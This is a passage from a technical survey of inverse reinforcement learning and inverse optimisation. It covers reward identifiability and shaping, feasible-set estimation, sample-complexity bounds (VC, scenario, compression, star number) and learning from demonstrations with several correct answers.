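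Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As with single choices, the scale of R is arbitrary. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant c to every state also leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. It adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, or ten times the constant when γ = 0.9. (This assumes that the process never ends. If some routes have more stages than others, a constant per stage favours the longer or the shorter ones.)

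*Potential shaping* is a more troublesome change to the reward. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state that is 0 where the process ends. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

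Suppose a commuter can drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward is shaped with a potential Φ that is 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, take the bridge road | −4 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| On the bridge, drive on | −10 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| At home, take the tunnel road | −2 | −2 |
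| In the tunnel, drive on | −20 | −20 |

The bridge route is worth −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13 under the true reward and 5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −13 under the shaped reward. The tunnel route is worth −20 under both. The commuter therefore takes the bridge either way, even though the shaped reward makes the bridge road's value positive and doubles the penalty for the bridge itself.

Now the bridge closes, and the police divert everyone on the bridge road into the tunnel. The bridge road is now worth −4 − 18 = −22 to the commuter, so the commuter takes the tunnel road, which is worth −20. A learner who uses the shaped rewards in the table values the bridge road at 5 − 18 = −13 and takes it. The extra 9 at home used to offset the −10 on the bridge, but with the diversion the learner gets the 9 without the −10.

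If the learner attaches rewards to whole transitions, the extra 9 belongs to arriving on the bridge and a diverted car doesn't collect it, but behaviour then leaves even more of the reward undetermined. Before the closure, no one ever went from the bridge road into the tunnel, so the reward for that transition could have been any number without affecting behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, whatever expected values we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward fits the old environment perfectly and gives those actions those values in the new one.

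Cao and colleagues count exactly how much freedom remains when rewards depend on the state and the action. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (known as *entropy regularisation*), and so takes better actions more often without always taking the best. This tells the learner more than perfect choices would, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even so, for every function v on the states, the reward

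f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy π. Here λ is the weight on the bonus, and the expectation is over the next state s′. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies four independent probabilities per state, or 80 in all, so 20 numbers remain free. They are the values of v, which amount to a choice of potential, and no quantity of data from the same environment will reveal them.

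### Watching the expert in a second environment

The closure misled the learner, but a learner who observes the commuter both before and after it can reject the shaping in the table. With the bridge closed, both roads lead to the tunnel, so any shaping in that environment must change the rewards of both roads equally. The shaping in the table raised one road's reward by 9 and left the other's unchanged.

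Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors, and the two environments differ enough, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations and 40 unknowns, which are the 20 values of v in each environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method can fail when a change to the reward counts as shaping in both environments, with a different potential in each. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study the same two-expert setting and test for failure by checking whether a matrix built from the two environments has the largest possible rank.

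These results assume that the learner knows both policies exactly, and the rank test is unreliable with a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states in which the expert earns 1 per step in the second state and nothing in the first. In one environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes next, and in the other they have a tiny effect, of size β, in only one state. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero. But the expert's behaviour barely depends on its reward in either of them, so the reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state, the reversed reward makes leaving the better choice.

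Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes/no test with a graded measure, the angles between the two environments' spaces of shaping terms. They prove that if these angles are large enough relative to the remaining error, a reward that nearly explains both experts' choices will work in any environment. With a single expert, they prove a similar guarantee only for small changes to the environment.

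A learner that can design the environments needs few of them. Amin and Singh assume that the learner can set the transition probabilities freely and then see the expert's complete policy. The learner first pairs off the states and lets the expert either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a second series of pairings finds the worst. In each remaining state, the learner then offers the expert a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds through bisection, the learner finds where each state's reward lies between the two extremes. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent of the range, each of the three stages takes seven experiments, or 21 in all.

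Few real experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a restricted version in which the learner could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10. Their best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

The later *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also aims to generalise to new tasks. It also covers the case where an adversary chooses the tasks, and bounds the learner's mistakes in that case, much as the online theory does for single choices.

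### Reporting every reward that fits

A more cautious learner can decline to choose a single reward. In the city without middling tolls, it would report that the driver values a minute at between 30 and 70 cents, and a planner would then know not to rely on it for a charge of 50. Metelli and colleagues proposed the sequential version in 2021, which estimates the *feasible set* of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

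With unlimited data, the consistency set shrinks to the feasible set. Learning the feasible set to within a small error is a well-defined task, and some algorithms do it with a PAC guarantee when the learner can explore the environment and question the expert in any state. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers the more common case, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings.

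Lazzati and colleagues first relax the definition used by Metelli and colleagues, which required the expert's action to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never visits. Recordings can't show what the expert would do in those states. The relaxed definition requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible total reward from the usual starting point. Even the set of rewards that meet this weaker requirement is impossible to learn in general, because it depends on where the untried actions lead. For example, if nobody in the recordings took the tunnel road, the learner can't determine whether it ends in a tunnel or at the office door.

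Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the untried actions lead, and the outer set contains the rewards that do so for at least one possibility of where those actions lead. Their algorithms estimate both sets to any desired accuracy, with high probability, from a number of trajectories that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. One of the algorithms also ensures that the true feasible set contains the estimated inner set and lies inside the estimated outer set.

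The commuter shows why both are necessary. The commuter's own reward is not in the inner set, because if the tunnel road led straight to the office, it would be worth −2 and taking the bridge for −13 would be a mistake. A reward that gives 0 for doing what the commuter did and −1 for anything else is certainly in the inner set. It is safe for imitation, but it describes the commuter's habits and includes nothing about tolls or time. The outer set contains the commuter's own reward, along with every other reward that the recordings don't exclude. A PAC guarantee for these sets means that the learner has drawn their boundaries accurately, but the sets may still be enormous.

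### From a prediction bound to a parameter bound

Prediction error does limit parameter error when the contexts cover the range between the estimated and true parameters. In the driver's case, the learner mispredicts only when the toll falls between its estimate of v and the true value. If tolls have a probability density of at least p per dollar throughout that range, a misprediction probability of at most ε puts the estimate within ε/p dollars of the true value.

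If tolls are spread evenly between nothing and $1 per minute saved, p is 1, so the 74 trips that guaranteed an error of at most 5 per cent are also enough to locate v to within 5 cents, with the same 95 per cent confidence. If tolls near the true value are a hundred times rarer, the same precision takes about 7,400 trips. In the city with no tolls between 30 and 70 cents, p is zero in that range, so the argument gives no bound on the error in v.

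Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for decisions over time. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features and that a whole trajectory, not a single choice, is the unit of data. The learner fits the weights on the assumption that the expert has a taste for randomness of known strength, as in Cao and colleagues' model. Once the number of trajectories n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

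(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*) is at most of order d* · log(1/δ)/n,

apart from a term that shrinks like 1/n². The matrix H measures how strongly behaviour responds to a change of the weights in each direction. The *effective dimension* d* equals λd if the environment is deterministic and the model is right, and it can be larger otherwise. In the deterministic case they also prove that no estimator can do better than order λd/n, so the rate is right up to logarithms. If no reward in the class explains the expert, the theorem still holds, with θ* as the best-fitting weights instead of the expert's own.

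The theorem requires H to have a minimum curvature κ > 0 in every direction, so every change in the weights must affect behaviour. This excludes the unidentifiable cases. The ordinary squared distance between θ̂ and θ* can also be 1/κ times as large as the bound, so if behaviour hardly responds to a weight, and its curvature is a thousandth of another's, it can take a thousand times as many trajectories to learn.

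Parameter error measured with H is another measure of imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it is equivalent, up to constants, to a standard distance between the trajectories that the two sets of weights produce. Any further information about the reward in the bound comes from κ, which plays the same role as the density p did for the driver.

### Choosing where to watch

If an environment has little curvature in some direction, the learner can request demonstrations from the expert in another environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first cycles through the list until its estimate is good enough to show which environments would be informative. After that, it always chooses the one that would reveal most about the directions in which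 its estimate is least certain.

With n rounds of m trajectories each, the regret of using the learned reward in the worst environment on the list is at most of order d* · d_U/(nm), up to logarithms, provided m is not too large. Here d_U is the number of directions in which some environment on the list reveals the reward. The length of the list affects only the opening phase. For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term for directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. Further demonstrations do not reduce this term.

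In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They chose the environments so that some were much more alike than others, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Worst regret (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Active choice after an opening cycle | 13.6 |
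| Cycling through all ten environments | 19.6 |
| Copying the expert's policy from one environment | 20.0 |
| Learning the reward from one environment | 24.4 |

The best method skips the opening phase that the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The last two rows are more surprising, because the reward learned in a single environment did worse than copied behaviour, although a common argument for inferring rewards is that they survive a change of environment better. The same happened when the ten environments were all about equally different from one another (18.2 against 15.1). A learned reward seems to transfer better than copied behaviour only when it is inferred from varied evidence.

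Villin and colleagues also ran the method on 100 random mazes. Without the opening phase, it needed 20 trajectories to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal and so wandered at random. This wandering showed that all the squares the expert could reach were worth the same.

### When imitation is enough

Many applications, however, don't need a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert acted needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The expert's policy determines exactly that class of rewards, provided that the expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions. For example, the commuter's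 shaped reward still leads to a good route to work as long as the bridge stays open.

Imitating an expert may not require a reward at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out in *Fast Rates* that copying the policy directly can achieve the same d/n rate. They recommend inferring a reward when the reward has a simple form and the policy doesn't, and copying the policy in the opposite case.

Critics of learned rewards answer that a reward can look accurate and still lead to bad behaviour when optimised. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which the learned rewards seemed very close to the true ones on the training data, but optimising them drove the agent into situations outside those data, where the learned rewards were too high. As a simple example, suppose a learned reward is right about 999 routes and far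 too high for one, and the data contain all the routes equally often. An optimiser will take the overrated route every time, even though the reward is wrong in only one case in a thousand.

An overrated route is less of a problem for the inverse optimisation bounds than for a bound on average reward error. If the route is on every menu, the mismatch is 100 per cent, so a low mismatch rules out an objective that overrates it. The problem remains when the route is new, because the mismatch was measured on menus that didn't include it.

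A learned reward is safe to optimise more generally only if it ranks policies roughly as the true reward does. *STARC* (2023) measures this with distances between rewards that bound worst-case regret from above and below. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, though this is a strong notion of regret, which the paper suggests relaxing. Someone who only wants the best policy doesn't need the reward to rank the others correctly.

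A learner doesn't always need the true reward in unfamiliar contexts either. In the online setting, a learner who wrongly recommends paying the city's new 50-cent charge loses 5 cents per minute saved, but learns from the driver's refusal that a minute is worth at most 50 cents. A planner who must set the charge before anyone has driven under it gets no such correction.

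## How many demonstrations are needed: actions, parameters and the logarithm

The VC bound contains logarithms of K and of the sample size, and the scenario bound contains neither. Both theorems are correct, but the VC bound covers every objective in the consistency set, while the scenario bound covers only the one that minimises a fixed criterion. An example with three weights shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

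### Three weights and a great many actions

Suppose the modeller fixes the first of the three weights at 1. Each candidate objective is then θ = (1, p), where p is a point in the plane. Take N contexts and place 2^N points on the unit circle, one for each subset of the contexts. In context i, we want the expert's action to be greedy for exactly the candidates inside the polygon with corners at the points whose subsets contain i.

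In one menu that achieves this, the expert's action has features (0, 0, 0), so it always scores zero. Each side of the polygon lies on a line ⟨n, p⟩ = b, where n is the outward unit normal. For each side, the menu also has a rival action with features (−b, n). It scores ⟨n, p⟩ − b, which is positive exactly when p lies beyond that side. The expert's action is therefore greedy under p if and only if p lies in the polygon. Half of all subsets contain i, so the polygon has 2^(N−1) sides and the menu has 2^(N−1) + 1 actions.

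For N = 3 there are eight points and five actions per menu, and the following arrangement works.

| Angle on the circle | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of contexts | 1, 2, 3 | none | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |

In context 3, for example, the polygon is the square with corners at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. All three polygons contain the centre of the circle in their interior, so we can put the expert there, with θ* = (1, 0, 0). Every rival then scores −b, which is negative, and the expert's action is the unique best one. (For larger N, put the full set near 0 degrees, {1} and its complement near 120, and {2} and its complement near 240. Every polygon then has a corner near each of the three directions, so it surrounds the centre.)

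A point on the circle lies in a polygon only if it is one of the corners. The objective for a subset S therefore accepts the expert's action in the contexts in S and rejects it in the others. Every subset has such an objective, so the class can label these N context-action pairs in every possible way, and its VC dimension D is at least N. If menus can be arbitrarily large, D is infinite even with only three weights. The earlier upper limit on D, of order d log K, therefore has to include the log K factor.

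All N pairs here contain the expert's own action, so Fatemi and colleagues' objection that D counts labellings of arbitrary pairs doesn't help. Jha and Zick's dimension, which holds the true problem fixed, is also at least N.

Suppose a learner notes which contexts have come up so far and reports the point for exactly that subset. This rule is sample-consistent, since every demonstrated action is optimal under the reported objective. But the expert's action is not optimal under that objective in any context the learner hasn't seen. If there are 2T equally likely contexts, T demonstrations cover at most half of them, so the set-level mismatch is at least 50 per cent for every sample and about 61 per cent on average. More data do not help if the number of contexts grows with the sample. Ties don't cause the failure, because if we enlarge all the polygons very slightly, the reported point lies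 strictly inside the consistency set and the rule fails just as badly.

A learner with a fixed convex criterion does well on the same problem. Choosing the shortest consistent θ would be right immediately, but only because we put the expert at the centre, so suppose instead that the learner reports the consistent point closest to some point q far outside the circle. The consistent points form a polygon, because they are an intersection of polygons. The point closest to q lies either on one side or at a corner, so it is determined by one or two sides, which come from at most two demonstrations. Removing any other demonstration leaves the answer unchanged. By the leave-one-out argument, the expected mismatch is at most 2/(T + 1). (The general formula with d = 3 gives 3/(T + 1), and fixing the first weight reduces the numerator by one.) With 300 demonstrations, the average mismatch is below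 0.7 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the other rule.

This example needs very large menus. To mislead a learner that has seen 300 demonstrations, it needs 600 contexts with 2⁵⁹⁹ + 1 actions each. With only 15 actions per context, it can have at most four contexts. The size of D is a practical problem mainly when the expert chooses from a continuum or a combinatorial set, such as all the paths through a road network.

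### Which property of the rule matters

Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, had already published a similar construction for general scenario programs. Their decisions are points in a disc, their constraints include polygons with corners on an arc, and their rule picks the point furthest to the right that satisfies the sampled constraints. They also add some horizontal constraints, which allow the rule to return every point on the arc. The set of possible outputs therefore also has infinite VC dimension, so the VC argument fails even if it counts only the decisions that the rule can return. The rule still has a PAC guarantee because it solves a convex scenario program in the plane.

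They also define a dimension for the decision rule, the *dVC dimension*. It is the size of the largest set of constraints such that, whichever of them the rule is given, its decision satisfies those and violates all the rest. They prove that a rule with infinite dVC dimension can't have a PAC guarantee. One such rule reports the subset of contexts seen so far. A more natural example is planning a robot's path around a barrier at an unknown angle, given a sample of possible angles. Choosing the shortest path that avoids all the sampled barriers has infinite dVC dimension, because the path cuts every corner that the sample allows. If the path has to be a parabola, a single barrier determines it, and the rule has a PAC guarantee.

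However, Berger and Jungers give a counterexample showing that finite dVC dimension is not sufficient. They also point out that if a guarantee has to cover every decision that fits the sample, finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient. The VC argument therefore needs D to be finite, because it covers every such decision.

### A lower bound for every learner

No learner can improve on d/T by more than a constant factor. Fatemi and colleagues prove this using menus of two actions. A context is a vector s with d entries. One action has s as its features, and the other has only zeros. The expert takes the first action when ⟨θ*, s⟩ is positive, so predicting the expert amounts to learning on which side of a hyperplane through the origin each s lies. This class has VC dimension d, and Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that every learner then needs at least on the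 order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. This limit applies even to learners who toss coins or who predict actions without reporting any objective. It concerns action-level mismatch, since the all-zero objective would have no set-level mismatch at all.

The d term comes from rare contexts that each give information about only one weight, like the pairs of actions eᵢ and −eᵢ in the online setting, which keep the average mismatch above about 0.18d/T. The log(1/δ) term comes from the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose that one context has probability just above 5 per cent and offers a real choice, while all other contexts offer only one action. A sample of 44 demonstrations misses that context with probability just over 10 per cent. The learner must then guess, and if the expert's preference there is equally likely to go either way, the guess is wrong half the time. The error therefore exceeds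 5 per cent in more than 5 per cent of samples, so no learner can guarantee 5 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence from 44 demonstrations, even with a single unknown weight. The 74 trips that were enough for the driver are less than twice that number.

### One hard problem for a whole class of estimators

The rare contexts in this lower bound get rarer as T grows, so the hard problem changes with the sample size. It can also depend on the learner. The bound therefore shows that every learner does badly on some problem, which is weaker than showing that every learner does badly on the same problem.

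The stronger claim is false if we allow all learners, because for any problem there is a learner that ignores the data and always reports that problem's θ*. Requiring the learner to minimise a convex criterion doesn't exclude this one, since it could minimise J(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖². Fatemi and colleagues therefore have to restrict the class of learners to say anything about a fixed problem. They consider estimators that report the consistent objective furthest in some direction, and they find one problem on which all of these do badly.

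This problem, with actions between −1 and 1 and contexts in random directions, also gave the d log T lower bound on regret. For every estimator in the class and every T from d upwards, the chance that the mismatch exceeds ε is exactly the binomial sum in Campi and Garatti's theorem, so their bound cannot be improved for scenario programs in general. The result doesn't depend on large menus, because the greedy action is always −1, 0 or 1, and we could delete all the others.

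The result is less informative about estimators that people would want to use. The incenter estimator, for example, makes no further mistakes on this problem after one demonstration. For estimators outside the restricted class, we have only the weaker kind of lower bound, which gives the rate but not the constant.

### When the logarithm of the sample size is real

The polygons show that log K matters for arbitrary consistent rules. The other logarithm, in the sample size, matters for these rules even when K = 2.

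The first of three weights is again fixed at 1, and the expert is at p = 0. The directions u₁, …, u_m are evenly spaced around a circle. Context i offers the expert's action, with all features zero, and one rival with features (−1, uᵢ). The expert's action is optimal under a candidate p in context i when ⟨p, uᵢ⟩ ≤ 1. Moving p slightly more than one unit from the origin in the direction uᵢ violates this condition in context i only. So until the learner has seen all m contexts, some objective consistent with the demonstrations is wrong in exactly one unseen context. If the contexts are equally likely, its mismatch is 1/m.

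Seeing all m contexts takes about m ln m demonstrations. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take a long time to turn up. With 100 contexts, the average is 519 demonstrations. After 460, at least one context is still more likely than not to be missing, in which case some objective consistent with the demonstrations has a mismatch of 1 per cent. For an estimator with a fixed convex criterion, the average mismatch after 460 demonstrations is at most 2/461, or 0.43 per cent.

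The largest m for which such an arrangement exists is the *star number* of the class. Hanneke (2015) proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that if the star number is finite, the worst consistent rule has an error of order 1/T for every distribution. If it is infinite, the best possible guarantee for that rule is of order (log T)/T. The circle arrangement exists for any m, so the star number is infinite for linear scores with three or more weights.

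We can also construct an example in which d multiplies the logarithm. Suppose the objective has g separate pairs of weights, so that d = 2g + 1, and each pair has its own circle of m contexts. The worst consistent objective can be wrong once on every circle, and its mismatch stays at about 1/m until T reaches roughly gm ln m, at which point the mismatch is about g(ln m)/T. The VC bound therefore has the right form for arbitrary consistent rules, although its constants may be far too large.

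*A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Auer and Ortner, 2007) gives another case of this in learning theory. It studies classes in which the overlap of any two rules is also a rule. For some of these classes, certain consistent algorithms need on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε training examples, while a better algorithm needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

The rate also depends on the distribution of contexts. Balcan and Long proved in 2013 that every consistent linear classifier through the origin reaches the rate without the logarithm if the data have an isotropic log-concave distribution, and Hanneke recovers this result from a more general bound. *Isotropic* means centred on zero with equal variance in every direction. Log-concave distributions include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex body. A distribution that gives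 positive probability to each of several separate points on a circle is far from log-concave.

### Rules that avoid it

One way to avoid the logarithm is to use the closure rule, which accepts a case only if every rule consistent with the data accepts it. As it sees more data, the set of cases on which it errs can only shrink. Hanneke shows that this property is enough to remove the logarithm for intersection-closed classes, a question Auer and Ortner had left open in general. The learner who always reports the driver's lowest consistent value of time also has this property.

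Voting can remove the logarithm for every class of finite VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) credits Simon with a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate data, which reduced the logarithm to a very slowly growing function. Hanneke then removed that function with a vote among classifiers trained on carefully chosen overlapping parts of the sample. In inverse optimisation, the vote would be over the actions that are optimal under different learned objectives. Like Dewasurendra's online learner, it would predict choices without identifying an objective.

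*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under general conditions, some learner that always reports a member of the class can avoid the logarithm and achieve the best dependence on ε exactly when the class's *dual Helly number* is finite. This number, which comes from a version of Helly's theorem, is the smallest k such that every set of labelled cases that no member of the class fits has a subset of at most k cases that no member fits. For half-spaces in n dimensions, k is n + 2.

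The scenario bound also relies on Helly's theorem, whereas the VC dimension ignores convexity.

Bousquet and colleagues also prove that the support vector machine needs only on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples to learn half-spaces, which answers a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974. The bound on its average error had been known since 1966. Their proof applies to any *stable* compression scheme, meaning one that keeps the same examples when we delete one that it had discarded. If the scheme keeps at most ℓ examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is below

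(2/(T − 2ℓ)) · (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

I would date the answer for classifiers through the origin to 2008, because Campi and Garatti's theorem already covers the support vector machine in that case, as it does in inverse optimisation.

Stability doesn't help unless ℓ is also small. The rule that outputs exactly the contexts seen is stable, because deleting a repeated context doesn't change its output. But it has to keep one example of every context, so ℓ grows with the sample.

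### The bounds in numbers

For 10 weights, 15 actions and δ = 0.1, the table gives the largest mismatch that each argument allows with 300 demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations it requires to lower that limit to 5 per cent.

| Argument | Mismatch allowed at T = 300 | Demonstrations for 5 per cent | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC: counting patterns of behaviour | 77% | about 6,400 | every consistent objective |
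| Compression, as in Margellos and colleagues | 14% | about 1,130 | rules that keep 10 demonstrations |
| Stable compression, as in Bousquet and colleagues | 11.5% | 667 | stable rules that keep 10 demonstrations |
| Scenario program, explicit formula | 8.2% | 493 | one fixed convex criterion |
| Scenario program, exact binomial sum | 4.7% | about 280 | one fixed convex criterion |

The first row uses the version of the VC argument that counts patterns directly. If we use the VC dimension instead, with its upper limit of 83, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative.

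The number of actions explains only part of the gap between the first and last rows, since the VC figure would still be 52 per cent with two actions instead of 15. Much of the rest may be due to the proof being loose. With four circles of 30 contexts each, which take nine weights, the worst consistent objective has an average mismatch of at least 3 per cent after 300 demonstrations. That is more than a good rule would have, but far below 77 per cent.

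The last two rows come from the same theorem. The explicit formula is easier to use but requires about 210 more demonstrations, so solving the binomial sum numerically is better when demonstrations must be paid for. On average over samples, the scenario bound is 3.3 per cent and the lower bound of 0.18d/T is 0.6 per cent, so the best achievable worst-case average for 10 weights lies between the two.

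### What the simulations add

Fatemi and colleagues simulated experts with 5, 10 or 20 features, and the errors of all three estimators fell roughly as 1/T. Before each experiment, the researchers drew 15 random action vectors of length 1. Each context was a random square matrix with entries between −3 and 3, and multiplying an action vector by this matrix gave the action's features.

The three estimators were the shortest consistent weight vector that sums to 1, the incenter estimator, and the method that repeatedly corrects the most violated inequality. The incenter estimator did best at every number of features.

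I think the incenter helps because it lies well inside the consistency set. Among weights that sum to 1, the shortest vector gives every feature equal weight, so the first estimator returns the consistent weights closest to equality. Unless equal weights are themselves consistent, the weights it returns lie on the boundary of the set, where a small difference from θ* in the wrong direction can change the action. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the incenter's margin helps by reducing ties, but ties almost never occur on fresh contexts here.

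The simulations can't show whether the logarithm is necessary, because their data are unusually favourable. For any two of the 15 actions, the difference between their feature vectors has independent entries with the same symmetric, log-concave distribution. If those two actions were the only choices, Balcan and Long's theorem would imply that every consistent estimator achieves the rate without the logarithm. The theorem doesn't directly cover choices among 15 actions, but there is little reason to expect random matrices to produce anything like the circle of contexts.

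With 10 features, going from 30 demonstrations to 300 cuts the explicit scenario bound tenfold and the VC bound about sevenfold, so a learner that followed the VC bound would be hard to distinguish by eye from one that followed the scenario bound. A more revealing experiment would use the circles and compare the incenter with a learner that deliberately picks the consistent objective with the most errors.

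These simulations also can't test whether the model suits real drivers or doctors, because the simulated expert follows it exactly. They are most useful for measuring how far typical errors fall below the guarantee, which can't be learned from a worst-case theorem.

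## Whether one demonstrated action is enough when several are optimal

Suppose two bridges have the same travel time and toll, but one has a better view. A driver who doesn't care about views has two best routes, and may take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Such ties can arise whenever the expert gives a feature no weight, even without a coincidence of prices. Fatemi and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the expert's best action is always unique, and their guarantee for the learner's own action depends on this assumption.

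With ties, action-level mismatch is not a sensible measure of error, because it counts against a learner who takes the other optimal bridge. Keeping it low can also be impossible. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an expert for whom two answers are correct in every context. A coin toss for each context fixes which one the expert always gives there. If there are 600 equally likely contexts, a learner with 300 demonstrations has seen at most half of them and can only guess the expert's answer in the rest. It therefore differs from the expert at least a quarter of the time on average, even though both answers are always correct.

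We can instead call an action *correct* if it is optimal under the expert's own objective, and count an error only when the learner's action is not correct. Each demonstration still shows the learner only one correct action and doesn't indicate whether there were others.

### Two rewards that fit every demonstration

In the simplest case that Joshi and colleagues study, a reward gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to others. We say a reward accepts the answers it gives 1. The learner knows a finite class R of candidate rewards, one of which is the expert's.

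Their first example has two answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rewards. In every context, 0 is the only optimal answer under the first reward, while both answers are optimal under the second. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration is a 0. Since 0 is optimal under both rewards, no amount of data rules out the second. A learner that settles on the second reward may answer 1 in every new context and be wrong every time.

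The second reward resembles the all-zero objective, which makes every action greedy. When the expert's best action was unique, we could forbid the all-zero objective because it could not be the expert's. Here the expert may accept both answers, so the learner can't exclude the second reward in advance. It can still avoid all errors by answering 0, which is correct under both rewards. The consistent learner fails because it picks one reward instead of looking for an answer that is correct under all the remaining rewards.

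### Why maximum likelihood fails too

Maximum likelihood picks the policy that makes the observed answers most probable. It is the usual way to train a language model on sample answers, the application Joshi and colleagues have in mind. It works well when the learner has a short list of candidate policies that includes the expert's. A short list of rewards does not provide such a list of policies, because a reward does not specify how the expert chooses among the correct answers. Joshi and colleagues try two ways of turning rewards into policies, and both fail.

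One option is to allow every policy that gives only answers accepted by some reward in the class. In the two-reward example, the likelihood then depends only on the policy's answers in contexts that occurred in the sample. A maximum-likelihood policy may answer 1 in all the other contexts, so with 300 demonstrations from 30,000 equally likely contexts, it can be wrong at least 99 per cent of the time.

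The other approach is to allow just one policy per reward, which chooses uniformly among the answers that are optimal under that reward. Suppose there is a single context and two candidate rewards, with 100 optimal answers under the first, 101 under the second, and only one answer in common. The second reward is the true one, and the expert always gives the shared answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so maximum likelihood selects the first, whose other 99 answers are all wrong. The learner is then right 1 per cent of the time, even though every demonstration showed it a correct answer.

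Policies of this second kind still have a weak guarantee. With on the order of (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, the chosen policy gives a correct answer with probability at least 1/κ in all but a fraction ε of contexts, where κ is the length of the longest list. For essays or proofs, where slight changes of wording produce new correct answers, κ is enormous, so 1/κ is close to zero.

### Voting, and reweighting the votes

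A learner can also keep every reward under which all the answers demonstrated so far are optimal, and give the answer that is optimal under the most of them. In the two-reward example, 0 is optimal under both rewards and 1 under only one, so the learner is always right.

In general, if some answer is optimal under every remaining reward, the learner picks such an answer, and it is correct because the true reward is among them. Otherwise, any answer the expert shows is suboptimal under at least one remaining reward, which the learner then discards. Majority voting therefore makes at most |R| − 1 errors.

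Joshi and colleagues show that the learner can make nearly half that many errors. Suppose there are 500 contexts and the true reward accepts only answer 1. For each context, add two rewards that accept only 0 there and accept both answers everywhere else, for a total of 1,001 rewards. When the contexts come up one after another, 0 gets every vote but one in each context, while 1 gets every vote but two, so the learner wrongly answers 0. The demonstration then removes only the two rewards belonging to that context, so the learner makes an error on all 500. With random contexts, it is still wrong at least half the time after 250 demonstrations.

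If exactly one of the two answers were correct, each error would eliminate every reward that voted for the wrong answer, at least half of those remaining, so the learner could err at most nine times. Here those rewards remain because the expert's answer is also correct under them.

The remedy is to reweight the votes, using the update that Dewasurendra's online learner later applied at many levels of precision at once. Every reward starts with weight 1, and the learner picks the answer with the largest total weight among the rewards under which it is optimal. After seeing the expert's answer, the learner deletes every reward under which that answer is not optimal. It then doubles the weight of each remaining reward under which its own answer is not optimal, because it never finds out whether its answer was wrong under the true reward.

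Let B be the weight of the rewards that accept only the learner's answer, and C of those that accept only the expert's. The learner's answer had the most support, so C ≤ B. The update adds C to the total weight and removes at least B, so the total never rises above its starting value, |R|. The true reward accepts every demonstration, so the learner never deletes it, and its weight doubles with every error. After M errors it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

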